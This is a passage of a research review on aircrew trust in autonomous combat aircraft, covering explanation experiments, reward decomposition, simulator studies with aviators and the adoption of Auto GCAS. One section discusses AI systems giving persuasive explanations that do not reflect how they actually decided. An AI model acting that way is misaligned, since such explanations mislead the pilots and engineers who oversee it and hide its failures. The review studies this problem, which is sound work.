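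Letting people ask for more reasoning is an obvious compromise if it can help them but takes time to read. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with a similar task, the first with 73 students. When participants could choose, they asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not improve their decisions.

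In these two experiments, the fuller display made people faster but no more accurate, even when they had no choice about seeing it. The researchers still found an improvement in accuracy when they pooled the results of their studies so far, so the effect is probably real but small enough for a single study to miss. They also note that in earlier work fuller reasoning did not offset the harm from severe time pressure, which is normal in a cockpit already overloaded with data.

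For that setting, Midwood (2026) suggests in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* that a recommendation, its rationale, the system's confidence and its next action may be more useful than an exhaustive explanation. This is a proposal from a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, not an experimental result. The student experiments provide stronger support for including the rationale than for including a confidence figure.

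Explanations may also matter less than whether the person agrees with the machine. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians without medical training for a study of triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. Participants read scenarios and decided whom to treat. They then read what a hypothetical automated decision-maker had done in a similar case and rated their trust in it. One group could click a button to see its explanation, another saw the explanation automatically, and a third got none.

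The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the machine had made the same choice as the participant. They were about a third lower with no explanation than with one behind a button, but a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if explanations made no difference. Showing the explanation automatically was no better than putting it behind a button. Smith and colleagues write that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the machine, but their analysis found no statistically significant evidence of this.

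When an autonomous teammate surprises a flight lead, it has often done something the lead would not have chosen. Any explanation it gives afterwards therefore has to overcome the lead's disagreement. The triage participants seem to have cared more about whether they agreed with a decision than about whether they got an explanation.

### What a wingman could report

Suppose a flight lead has sent a CCA ahead to watch a bridge. The CCA detects what seems to be a missile battery's radar to the north, stops watching the bridge and turns east. People speak at roughly two and a half words a second, so about five words fit in two seconds and about 50 in 20.

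| Time available | Possible report | Levels covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | "Breaking east, missile radar north." | The action (level 1) and its immediate cause (level 2) |
| Twenty seconds | "Stopped watching the bridge. New missile radar twelve miles north; planned route crosses its range. Going around to the east. Back over the bridge in four minutes, with fuel for ten minutes there. Radar type uncertain, one sensor only." | All three, with a forecast and the source of doubt (level 3) |
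| Debrief | Recording of the radar signal and how the software classified it; the routes it compared; the rule or values that decided between them; its forecasts set against what happened; what would have changed its choice | All three, with evidence for each |

Chen and colleagues suggested that a hurried operator may need only the action and its likely outcome, such as "Breaking east, back in four." The two-second report in the table gives the cause instead. The search-robot experiment supports giving a reason drawn from the surroundings, and the lead needs to know about the missile radar anyway. But a lead whose attack depended on a continuous view of the bridge might well prefer to hear that the teammate will be back in four minutes. Squadrons could choose between the two reports in each mission's briefing.

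The 20-second version leaves out any overall confidence figure. The lead learns from "one sensor only" what the doubt is about, and another aircraft might be able to resolve it. The report begins with the bridge because the lead has just lost sight of it and may have other aircraft relying on that view.

If the radar turned out to belong to a weather station, the two-second report would have sounded just as convincing. Only the debrief material would show the flight lead that the CCA had misidentified the radar and then chosen a sensible route based on that mistake. This is an input error, and the fix is to change how the software classifies radar signals. If the recording showed that the software had correctly identified a weather station and turned away anyway, that would be a decision error, which would be much more puzzling.

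### Can a learned program give its reasons?

A CCA that ran on hand-written rules could report the rule that sent it east. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes decision trees and similar methods as easy to interpret but unable to cover every situation in air combat. Many researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network over repeated simulations so that its actions score more points, called rewards, for good results. Nobody writes down the resulting tactics as rules. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) adapted several explanation methods to simulated air combat. They consider the lack of explanations a constraint on using such programs in sensitive military settings.

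In *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024) used a method called reward decomposition, which splits a program's score into parts, to learn more about the program's goals. When they had set an earlier program to fight a copy of itself from a symmetrical starting position, it did better in some regions of the fight than in others for no obvious reason.

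The method works roughly like this:

1. The designers divide the reward into parts that a pilot would recognise. A simple version might have one for pointing at the opponent, one for staying out of the opponent's aim, and one for keeping a useful distance.
2. During training, the program learns to predict how much of each reward it will collect from now on if it makes a particular manoeuvre.
3. It adds up the predictions for each manoeuvre and flies the one with the highest total.
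4. To explain a choice, the researchers compare the parts for the manoeuvre it flew with the parts for one it rejected.
5. They repeat this for many positions, grouped into tactical regions, to see which reward dominates in each.

In symbols, if *s* is the current situation and *a* a possible manoeuvre, the program picks the *a* with the largest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*<sub>aim</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *Q*<sub>protection</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *Q*<sub>distance</sub>(*s*, *a*)

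where each *Q* on the right is the predicted future reward of one kind. With made-up numbers, a choice between two turns might look like this:

| Predicted reward | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | 4 | 6 |
| Protection | 5 | 1 |
| Distance | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

The program turns left, giving up two points of aim for four points of protection, so a debriefer could fairly say that it turned left to protect itself. If the regional summary showed protection dominating even when the program was behind its opponent and in no danger, the developers would have found that the program was too cautious.

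Saldiran and colleagues had to reduce the fight from three dimensions to two and limit the program to a small set of manoeuvres to get explanations this clear. They also report that in earlier studies people understood a program's preferences better when they saw its rewards split up, but found the split harder to follow in moving video than in still images. The method therefore seems better suited to a debrief, where the flight lead can freeze the recording, than to a cockpit. An alternative is to copy the program's behaviour into a decision tree, but a tree that performs as well as the program can grow too large to read.

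Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the program reached its decision. Reward decomposition can reasonably be called faithful because the program uses the numbers in the explanation to choose its manoeuvre. There is much less reason to think a language model's answers in the debrief are faithful. Even reasoning that a machine produces before it acts may play no part in the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robots that write out their reasoning, distinguishes an action generated through that reasoning from one generated alongside it. In the second case, a CCA could display "avoiding missile radar" while a separate computation turned it east.

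Reward decomposition can still mislead. The five points for protection are a forecast, and the table does not show what produced it. If the simulated opponents in training nearly always broke right, the network might have learned that turning left was safe against them. "It turned left for protection" would then be true, but a pilot would naturally assume that the program had detected a threat on the right. Against an opponent who broke left, the same turn could be disastrous, and the pilot could not have learned this from the explanation.

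*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one way to check an explanation. Researchers remove the information that the explanation identifies as critical and measure how far the program's performance drops. A large drop supports the explanation. Removing information identified as unimportant should make little difference.

Engineers could run a similar test on the CCA that left the bridge by replaying the mission in simulation with the missile radar deleted from the sensor data. If the CCA still turned east, the radar was probably not the reason, even if that explanation sounded sensible. If it stayed over the bridge, the radar mattered. That result needs care, because deleting the signal could create a scene unlike anything in the program's training, and the program might behave oddly for that reason alone.

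No single test can settle whether a model's explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely instead on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The thesis also warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures. The trust experiments give some reason to worry that this could happen with aircrew too. Participants in the river experiment responded well to a false reason, and the students with the automated adviser missed errors that were on their screens.

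### Briefing aircrew beforehand

A pilot who knows in advance how a CCA chooses its route will be surprised less often and will need fewer explanations in flight. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) tested whether telling people what to expect from a robot affected their trust in it. They asked participants about their trust and also measured how willing they were to do their own task while the robot worked unsupervised. Measured by that willingness, an explanation beforehand helped counteract the novelty of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar environment. This measure is useful to air forces because a flight lead who constantly watches a CCA gains little from its autonomy.

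Pharmer and colleagues found something similar with their ship-steering adviser. Rules for avoiding collisions at sea favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn is sometimes safer. In an earlier study, participants followed only 48% of the adviser's correct recommendations to turn left. The researchers then changed the adviser to take the rules into account, and told 72 new participants that it did. They followed 61% of the correct left-turn recommendations. People may be more willing to accept advice that breaks a rule if they know that the system takes the rule into account. But the two groups took part in different studies with different versions of the adviser, so the briefing may explain only part of the increase.

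The same participants' trust ratings were only loosely related to how often they followed the adviser (correlation 0.45). Differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance. A briefing could therefore change how pilots use a CCA with little effect on the trust they report, or the reverse.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a CCA mission. A model card is a short document describing what an AI system does, how it works and where it fails. Sixty students and university staff, nearly all experienced video-game players, flew a simulated aircraft alongside an automated one and tried to identify targets on a map. Beforehand, 20 read a six-page model card about the automated aircraft, 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 learned only how to give it commands. To identify a hostile target's weapon,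 an aircraft had to fly within the weapon's range, and the automated aircraft could survive more damage than the participant's.

Both kinds of preparation made participants more likely to give the dangerous job to the machine. The group without preparation also began to do this, but later. This is perhaps the most interesting result in the section for a squadron, because air forces want flight leads to send uncrewed aircraft ahead, and participants gave the machine the dangerous job sooner once they knew what it could withstand.

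The groups' average scores were still nearly identical. Those who had read the card tended to leave all the dangerous work to the machine. This kept their own aircraft safe but lost them the bonus for finishing early, which the best players earned by taking some risks themselves. The group that had read the card also overrode the machine more often and used its automatic mode less than the group that had practised with it. The practice group understood less about how the machine worked and reported more effort and frustration.

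In interviews, participants most valued knowing how the machine chose its targets and path, and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Most found the formulas behind its priorities too complicated to use during play. Eight of the 20 who read the card said they needed a round or two before they could use it. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation, which is close to what Wood proposed for handlers.

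Their machine followed fixed rules, so its card could accurately describe how it made decisions. The developers of a learned program would have to infer much of that from tests, and the card would be only as accurate as their methods. They would have to recheck it after every software update.

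## Simulator studies with military aviators: trust in behaviour

Most participants in the experiments on explanations had never flown a military aircraft. In a few simulator studies, researchers have recruited military aviators and recorded both what they handed over to a machine and what they said about it. The most detailed log comes from the US Army, where researchers recorded every time an aviator switched the automation on and how long it stayed on, though this automation was far simpler than a CCA.

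### Delegation, compliance and reliance

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators, who averaged about 2,190 flight hours, for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a technical report in the Army's 2026 series. Each aviator sat at a desktop computer and did four tasks at once: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, managing fuel, answering radio calls and watching for warning lights. They did this four times, for about five minutes each.

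Automation could take over any of the jobs. The researchers set it to be 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two. An aviator could switch it on at any moment, and a prompt suggested doing so when performance on a job fell below a threshold. Ranes and colleagues measured three behaviours:

- Delegation is switching the automation on without a prompt.
- Compliance is switching it on after a prompt.
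- Reliance is how long the automation stays on, whoever had the idea.

A pilot who expects a busy minute and hands fuel management to the automation early is delegating. One who struggles on alone until prompted to use the automation, and then accepts, is complying. If both leave it on for three minutes out of five, their reliance is the same, even though only the first planned ahead.

Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation, and after each trial they filled in another about this system. Those with more general trust also gave the system higher ratings. But neither score predicted whether they delegated, whether they complied or how long they left the system on.

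The job itself was a much better guide. With 17 aviators and four trials each, there were 68 chances to delegate each job:

| Job | Trials in which the aviator delegated it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managing fuel | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking the target | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Answering the radio | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Watching for warning lights | 24 of 68 | 35% |

Aviators have more to gain from handing over fuel and tracking, which need constant attention, than radio calls, which are intermittent. But they complied with prompts about equally often for every job, and more often when they felt busy. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one.

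Raising the automation's accuracy from 70% to 90% did not change how much participants used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough, which could explain what looks like poor calibration. This would be reasonable if even the less accurate automation did better than a person dividing their attention among four tasks. The difference between 70% and 90% is also hard to notice in five busy minutes, whereas F-16 pilots had years to get used to Auto GCAS.

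Aviators' scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time that they had the automation on. But those who used it more did not report a lower workload, which the researchers think is because they kept checking on it. If they are right, an autonomous wingman might improve a mission without making it feel any easier, which would be a concern for the fighter pilots whose biggest worry about such a wingman was extra work.

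The workload result has another possible explanation. The aviators chose their own level of automation, and they accepted more prompts when they were busy. Automation might therefore have made hard moments easier without lowering the average workload of the aviators who used it most, because they used it in the hardest moments.

Aviators also used the automation for longer when they chose it unprompted (delegation) than when they responded to a prompt (compliance). Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep using a machine when using it was their own idea. They may be right, but prompts appeared only after performance had slipped, so aviators who waited for one had less of the five minutes left to use the automation.

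### How wide is the gap between trust and use?

A sample of 17 can show that trust is not the main driver of behaviour, but it can't show that trust is irrelevant. If each aviator had supplied one trust score and one measure of use, the true correlation would have had to be about 0.63 or higher for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of that size would miss a correlation of 0.45, the figure from Pharmer and colleagues' ship-steering experiment, more than half the time. Four trials per aviator slightly improve the odds of detecting a correlation for trust in this system, but not for general trust.

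The aviators also risked only a low score. Pilots' doubts about a machine might influence their behaviour more when a mistake could kill someone.

Even so, the result should worry anyone planning to use questionnaires to decide whether a squadron is ready for CCAs. A commander would learn more by watching flight leads use the aircraft on a hard sortie.

### Asking before taking over

The same laboratory also tested whether aviators respond differently when the automation needs their approval before making a change. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do the same four jobs in ten-minute sessions, while software estimated their workload and moved jobs between them and the automation. In half of the sessions the software suggested each change and the aviator decided whether to accept it, while in the other half it made the changes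 automatically. The researchers also varied whether a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change.

Showing the panel did not reliably raise trust, but asking for consent did, at least on a combined measure of questionnaires, automation use and eye movements. The questionnaire answers barely changed, and the clearest single difference was in where the aviators looked. While the automation managed the fuel, they spent about 26% of their looking time on the fuel task if the software had taken it from them, and about 13% if they had agreed to hand it over.

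Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as distrust. However, software that takes over a task without the aviator's approval can also hand it back that way, so an aviator who fully trusted it to manage fuel would still have a good reason to check the tanks.

Their advice to hide the panel during most operations is harder to accept, because their own averages don't support their conclusion that it raised workload and made aviators worse at predicting what would happen next. On prediction questions scored from 0 to 1, aviators averaged 0.72 with the panel and 0.21 without it when the software took over, and 0.54 and 0.36 when the software asked. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed. They understood the current situation less well with the panel, so it may have had some drawback, but this evidence does not justify removing it.

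Asking for consent is also easier with fuel pumps than with a CCA, which is meant to choose its own manoeuvres. A flight lead who had to approve every turn would in effect be flying a second aircraft. A squadron could instead agree in the briefing on the few changes that need approval, such as leaving an assigned area or switching targets.

### One faulty aircraft among four

A flight lead may have several CCAs, one of which may be worse than the others. Earlier laboratory research, mostly with students, found that one unreliable machine could lower people's trust in the reliable machines around it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. If this also happened in flight, a single bad sensor could lead a pilot to keep four aircraft out of combat.

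*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues. Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. They monitored four CCAs, reported anything odd and picked one of the CCAs to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one of the CCAs made errors.

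Pilots trusted the sound aircraft about as much when a faulty one flew alongside as when none did, although the faulty one added to their workload. The researchers had given some of the CCAs different names and capabilities, expecting this to help pilots tell them apart, but it made no noticeable difference. Lyons told Dolan that the scenarios may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the capabilities.

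Thirteen pilots is a very small sample for showing that an effect is absent. Each pilot's trust in the sound aircraft can be compared with and without a faulty one present, and the size of the effect is then

*d* = average change in trust / standard deviation of the changes

With 13 people, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.85 or more, which is large for psychology. If the pilots' changes had a standard deviation of one point on a trust scale, the study would probably detect an average fall of 0.85 points but would miss a fall of half a point more than 60% of the time. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic collapse of trust in the whole formation, but it could easily have missed a moderate loss, and Lyons wants others to repeat it.

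The pilots' task may also have helped them, because looking for errors and reporting them meant they had to attribute each one to a particular aircraft. A pilot busy with an enemy fighter might remember only that "one of the drones" did something strange.

It is also unclear whether distrust should always be limited to one aircraft. If a CCA fails because of a cracked camera lens, the pilot has almost no reason to trust the other three less. If it misreads a situation because of its software, and the other three run the same software, they would probably make the same mistake in the same situation. A pilot who kept trusting them would be trusting them too much, even though the experiment would count this as good judgement. In a debrief, the lead would want to know which kind of fault it was before deciding which aircraft to send the next day.

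### Good and bad advice in an F-16 simulator

The four-wingman study asked pilots to judge how the aircraft behaved. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested how people respond to advice based on what the aircraft sense. Its 28 participants flew an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and half had little or no flying experience.

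The mission was to find and destroy enemy air defences. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, each with five signals that might come from real targets or decoys. The CCAs combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each signal, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The score was sometimes accurate and sometimes misleading. After each decision, the participant received a report on whether the signal had come from a target or a decoy.

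Participants could also open the score to see what each CCA's sensors had detected. This is close to what one of McCarthy and colleagues' respondents had asked for, and it let participants catch bad advice before acting on it. Scielzo and Lin do not report how often anyone used it. That count would have been useful, because checking the data is a good sign of how far someone trusts the summary.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet throughout each mission. Ratings averaged 3.82 in missions where the advice was good or started out good, and 2.37 where it was bad or started out bad. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified more signals correctly when the advice was good.

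Scielzo and Lin conclude that the accuracy of early recommendations sets the level of trust for the rest of a mission. Trust was about as high after three good recommendations followed by two bad ones as after five good ones, and about as low after three bad ones followed by two good ones as after five bad ones. Trust seemed to reset at the start of a new mission.

The paper's text and its table of conditions disagree about two of the missions. The table lists no good advice for the mission that the text describes as starting well. The text fits the results better, since people would probably not have trusted a system that was wrong every time.

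Even if the text's version is correct, the mission that started well had more good advice overall, with three good recommendations out of five compared with two out of five in the other mission. An average over the whole mission also includes the ratings people gave before the advice changed. A better test would use three good and three bad recommendations, reverse the order for half of the participants, and compare their ratings at the end. If first impressions are as strong as Scielzo and Lin believe, a CCA that handles its first few signals well could keep a pilot's confidence after its sensors have started to fail.

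The experiment may be consistent with the Army's finding about trust and use, even though participants' answers to a trust questionnaire after each mission were related to how many recommendations they had followed (correlation 0.48). The ratings they gave during the missions, which should be closer to what they were thinking when they acted, were not significantly related to compliance. The accuracy of the advice could also explain the correlation, even if trust had no effect on compliance. When the advice was good, participants did well by following it, which may have raised the trust they reported afterwards.

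In one of the two missions with extra work, participants who felt busier followed fewer recommendations, whereas the busier Army aviators had accepted more prompts. This may be because accepting a prompt relieved the Army aviator of a task, while accepting a recommendation to attack gave the F-16 pilot another one.

The averages of 3.82 and 2.37 combine pilots and novices, so neither measures how much pilots alone trusted the CCAs. The pilots reported more general trust in technology than the novices (3.96 versus 3.58 out of 5), but they were also about 17 years older on average.

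Both authors work for CAE USA, the simulator and training company that paid for the study. The difference in results between good and bad advice is so large that the funding probably explains little of it. More caution is needed about their recommendation that other researchers adopt the in-flight trust rating, which CAE researchers had tested in an earlier study. The rating tracked the quality of the advice well but was a poor guide to what people did.

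### Telling pilots where to look

All of these participants stayed on the ground, but Smith and Schnell (2026) studied the problem in flight in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. In their scenario, a pilot sits in a fighter while software flies it through a dogfight. The pilot has other work to do but must look up often enough to notice if the software is about to do something dangerous.

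Their participants went through live combat manoeuvres while the experiment simulated an autonomous agent flying the aircraft. They did combat-related tasks, sometimes with a system that tracked their attention and cued them to look where they were needed. The researchers measured the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust in the autonomy. With the cueing system on, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

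The lower workload is encouraging after the Army result. If aviators feel no relief from automation because they keep wondering whether to check it, cues showing them when to check might remove some of that burden. But the pilot would then depend on two systems. If the software flew towards the ground and the cueing system failed to give a cue, a pilot who had learned to wait for cues could be worse off than one who had never had them.

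The cueing system did not make the autonomy fly better, so higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. To show that cueing made trust better calibrated, researchers would need to vary how well the autonomy flew and see whether pilots with cueing took over more often when they should and less often when they shouldn't.

An earlier flight experiment had the same difficulty. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues looked for signs of trust in how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how often they glanced over to check it and how hard they were working. They left the task of separating appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust to later research. Eye tracking can show that a pilot rarely checks a system, but not whether the system is good enough to justify that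 trust.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) partly funded Smith and Schnell's work. Measurements of this kind are also moving into ordinary military flying. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command quotes an Air Force safety chief as saying that recent research had shown workload could be measured objectively during realistic missions.

### An automated pilot that says no

Unlike the pilots in the flight experiments, the participants in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, depended on an automated pilot because they could not fly. The 27 participants came from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Atlanta area, and 22 had no flight experience. They resemble a sensor operator in a surveillance aircraft more than a flight lead, but like a flight lead, they had to share control of a flight path with a machine.

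Each participant sat in a simulated cabin off the coast of San Diego and tried to find enemy ships among the neutral ones without flying into range of their weapons. An operational Navy pilot had helped to design the scenarios. The automated pilot flew a search pattern, and participants clicked on a map to send it somewhere else. It had four modes:

| Mode | What the automated pilot did with the participant's directions |
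|---|---|
| Waypoint | Always followed them |
| Collaborative | Accepted or refused them, without giving a reason |
| Collision avoidance | Followed them, but steered around enemy weapons |
| Search optimisation | Followed them, and offered a better search pattern on request |

The collaborative mode caused the most frustration. In interviews afterwards, participants attributed this mainly to the lack of any explanation for its decisions. They also tended to click on the map more often in this mode, possibly because they were repeating requests it had rejected. Yet they rated their own performance highest in the same mode.

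The mode's name probably didn't help, since "collaborative" may lead people to expect some discussion and this automated pilot offered none. According to *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, a presentation on the same experiment, participants with no experience of AI tended to be less satisfied with the automated pilot and said they had expected more of it.

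The experiment can't show how much an explanation would have helped, because it had no mode in which the machine refused a request and explained why, as the robot in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game did. Some of the frustration in the surveillance aircraft may have come from the refusal itself.

Collision avoidance was the participants' favourite. Like Auto GCAS, it used run time assurance. For each enemy ship, a safety program calculated

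*h* = *d*² − *R*²

where *d* is the distance to the ship and *R* is the range of its weapons. The value of *h* is positive while the aircraft is out of range and reaches zero at the edge. At every moment the program chose the course closest to the one the participant had asked for, on the condition that *h* did not fall too fast. The permitted rate shrank to zero at the edge, so the aircraft could approach the boundary but not cross it.

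This machine also overrode people, but they could see why on the map, and it still took them where they wanted to go by a slightly longer route. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (2024) reports that the aircraft suffered less damage in this mode than in the waypoint mode, but missions took longer. Participants adjusted their trust when the automated pilot failed.

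Across the whole experiment, Agbeyibor and colleagues found no clear relation between how much participants trusted the automated pilot and how well their missions went. This is not very surprising, since participants had to fly with it. A flight lead who found a CCA this frustrating could send it home, and an experiment that let participants refuse to fly with the automated pilot would show whether frustration leads them to do so.

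### Unreliable, but never unethical

These researchers varied how accurate the machine was, how much information it showed, whether it asked before acting and who had the final say. None of them tested a machine that knowingly broke a moral rule. The closest case was the automated pilot that refused requests without a reason, which was at worst uncooperative. Aviators can evidently tell a sound aircraft from a faulty one, but there is no evidence yet that they would respond to a breach of principle in the same way.

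Small changes to the F-16 simulator would be enough to test this. Its missions already included fishing boats, some of which turned hostile. In one version, a CCA could mistake a neutral boat for an enemy radar and recommend attacking it. In another, it could correctly identify the boat as neutral but still recommend the attack, because it gave more weight to destroying a real radar close by than to sparing the boat. The pilot would learn the reason afterwards, as in a debrief.

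The researchers could then record how often the pilot opened the confidence score during the next mission, and whether the pilot still used that CCA, or the other three, for strikes. The Army study is a good reason to record those choices directly, because asking pilots how much they trust the aircraft might not predict any of them.

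## A fielded safety system: how fighter pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

The aviators in the simulator studies risked little more than a low score. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 pilots have flown with Auto GCAS, a system that can take control of the aircraft from them near the ground, where an unnecessary manoeuvre or a missed one could kill them. Researchers interviewed the first test pilots to fly with the system, then asked squadron pilots about it over three years. In the first year, some units flew with it switched off, but by the third, trust in it was very high.

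### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS is designed to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which they may do when they are disoriented, overloaded, fixated on a target or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works, roughly as follows:

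1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path over that map.
3. It builds a profile of the ground ahead, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

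The hardest design question was when the system should intervene. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they dislike nuisance activations, which are interventions that come before they think one is necessary. Earlier designers had used height above the ground to judge what pilots would find too early, but the Auto GCAS team used time. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached their comfort limit, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

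The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. Engineers call this margin the nuisance budget, and it also has to cover any errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.

The height a jet loses in 1.5 seconds depends on its speed and dive angle. At 600 knots in a 30-degree dive, it loses about 500 feet a second, or roughly 750 feet in that time. At 300 knots and the same angle, it loses half as much. A system with one fixed trigger height would therefore activate too early in some dives or too late in others.

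A warning could not meet the same standard. Pilots need at least two seconds to react and begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come at least half a second earlier than they would accept. A warning also does nothing for an unconscious pilot. Taking over the controls turned out to interrupt pilots the least, even though one might expect them to resent it more than any other approach.

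The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. They expected the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record.

Pilots can see an intervention coming. When the system detects a possible collision, two chevrons (arrowheads pointing at each other) appear on the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They slide towards the middle and meet as the automatic pull-up begins. The pilot can recover the aircraft before then, and can also override the system.

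### Who has to vouch for it

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots before squadrons received Auto GCAS. The project ran from 2012 to 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. All the pilots had flown with the system, and half had at least two and a half years' experience with it. The researchers used a questionnaire and interviews, and spent time with the pilots at test missions, debriefs and meals.

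The test pilots said they would be more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer. But their respect for the Auto GCAS engineers had given them some trust in the system before they flew with it. A squadron pilot who has never met the engineers can still gain some of this trust from a test pilot who has. The equivalent for a CCA would be a pilot who has led one through hard missions and is willing to say where it failed.

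Vouching mattered partly because the system had opponents. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak", so good pilots would not need help. Supporters therefore promoted the system as improving combat ability as well as safety. Even the test pilots tended to say it was good for their colleagues, without mentioning themselves. Rumours also spread that the system had failed in crashes, although none of the crashed aircraft carried it.

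Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how their trust had changed relative to the system's ability. Most started with too little trust and ended slightly below the line for perfect calibration. Koltai and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as healthy scepticism, which the pilots had called an integral part of their training. But the pilots judged both the system's ability and their own trust in it, so the graph shows only that they believed they were well calibrated.

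*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the main reason the test pilots gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre much like the one they had learned in training.

However, the pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Those who tested the system during development typically wanted the display off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted it on. A pilot who can see exactly how close the pull-up is could use the chevrons to fly lower, so good transparency might encourage misuse in this case. Three of the 15 said that having Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one said he was already more comfortable flying lower because of it. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how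 low pilots fly with and without the chevrons.

These pilots had helped develop the system, which may have made them more favourable to it than squadron pilots would be. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge this and wanted someone to study pilots who had not helped develop it.

### Three years in the squadrons

The Air Force Research Laboratory ran that study from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, gives these results for F-16 pilots:

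| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Reported activations | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| Second | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| Third | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

The percentages appear to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and often confused it with something else or misunderstood what it did. Early errors made them uncertain. According to Lyons, technical information and pilots' beliefs about what caused the errors mattered most at this stage. A pilot who hears only that the jet "did something weird", and not which fault caused an unwanted pull-up, can't judge when it might happen again and has reason to doubt every flight. Pilots heard both good and bad stories about the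 system, and an early save greatly increased their trust.

Some units flew with the system off, which gave up its protection entirely. Others turned it off for formation flights and for checking another aircraft for battle damage, which may have been sensible because a violent pull-up is dangerous with another jet a few feet away. In both cases pilots followed their unit's practice, so their personal trust in the system may have made little difference to whether it was on.

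The event that Lyons calls the tipping point came in the second year, and Thuloweit describes it in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. On 5 May 2016 a trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising fighter manoeuvres with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron. He rolled, pulled hard and lost consciousness without his vision narrowing first, as it usually did. He woke to hear his instructor, in another F-16, repeating "recover", and saw the ground coming up fast. Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright, and he pulled up too.

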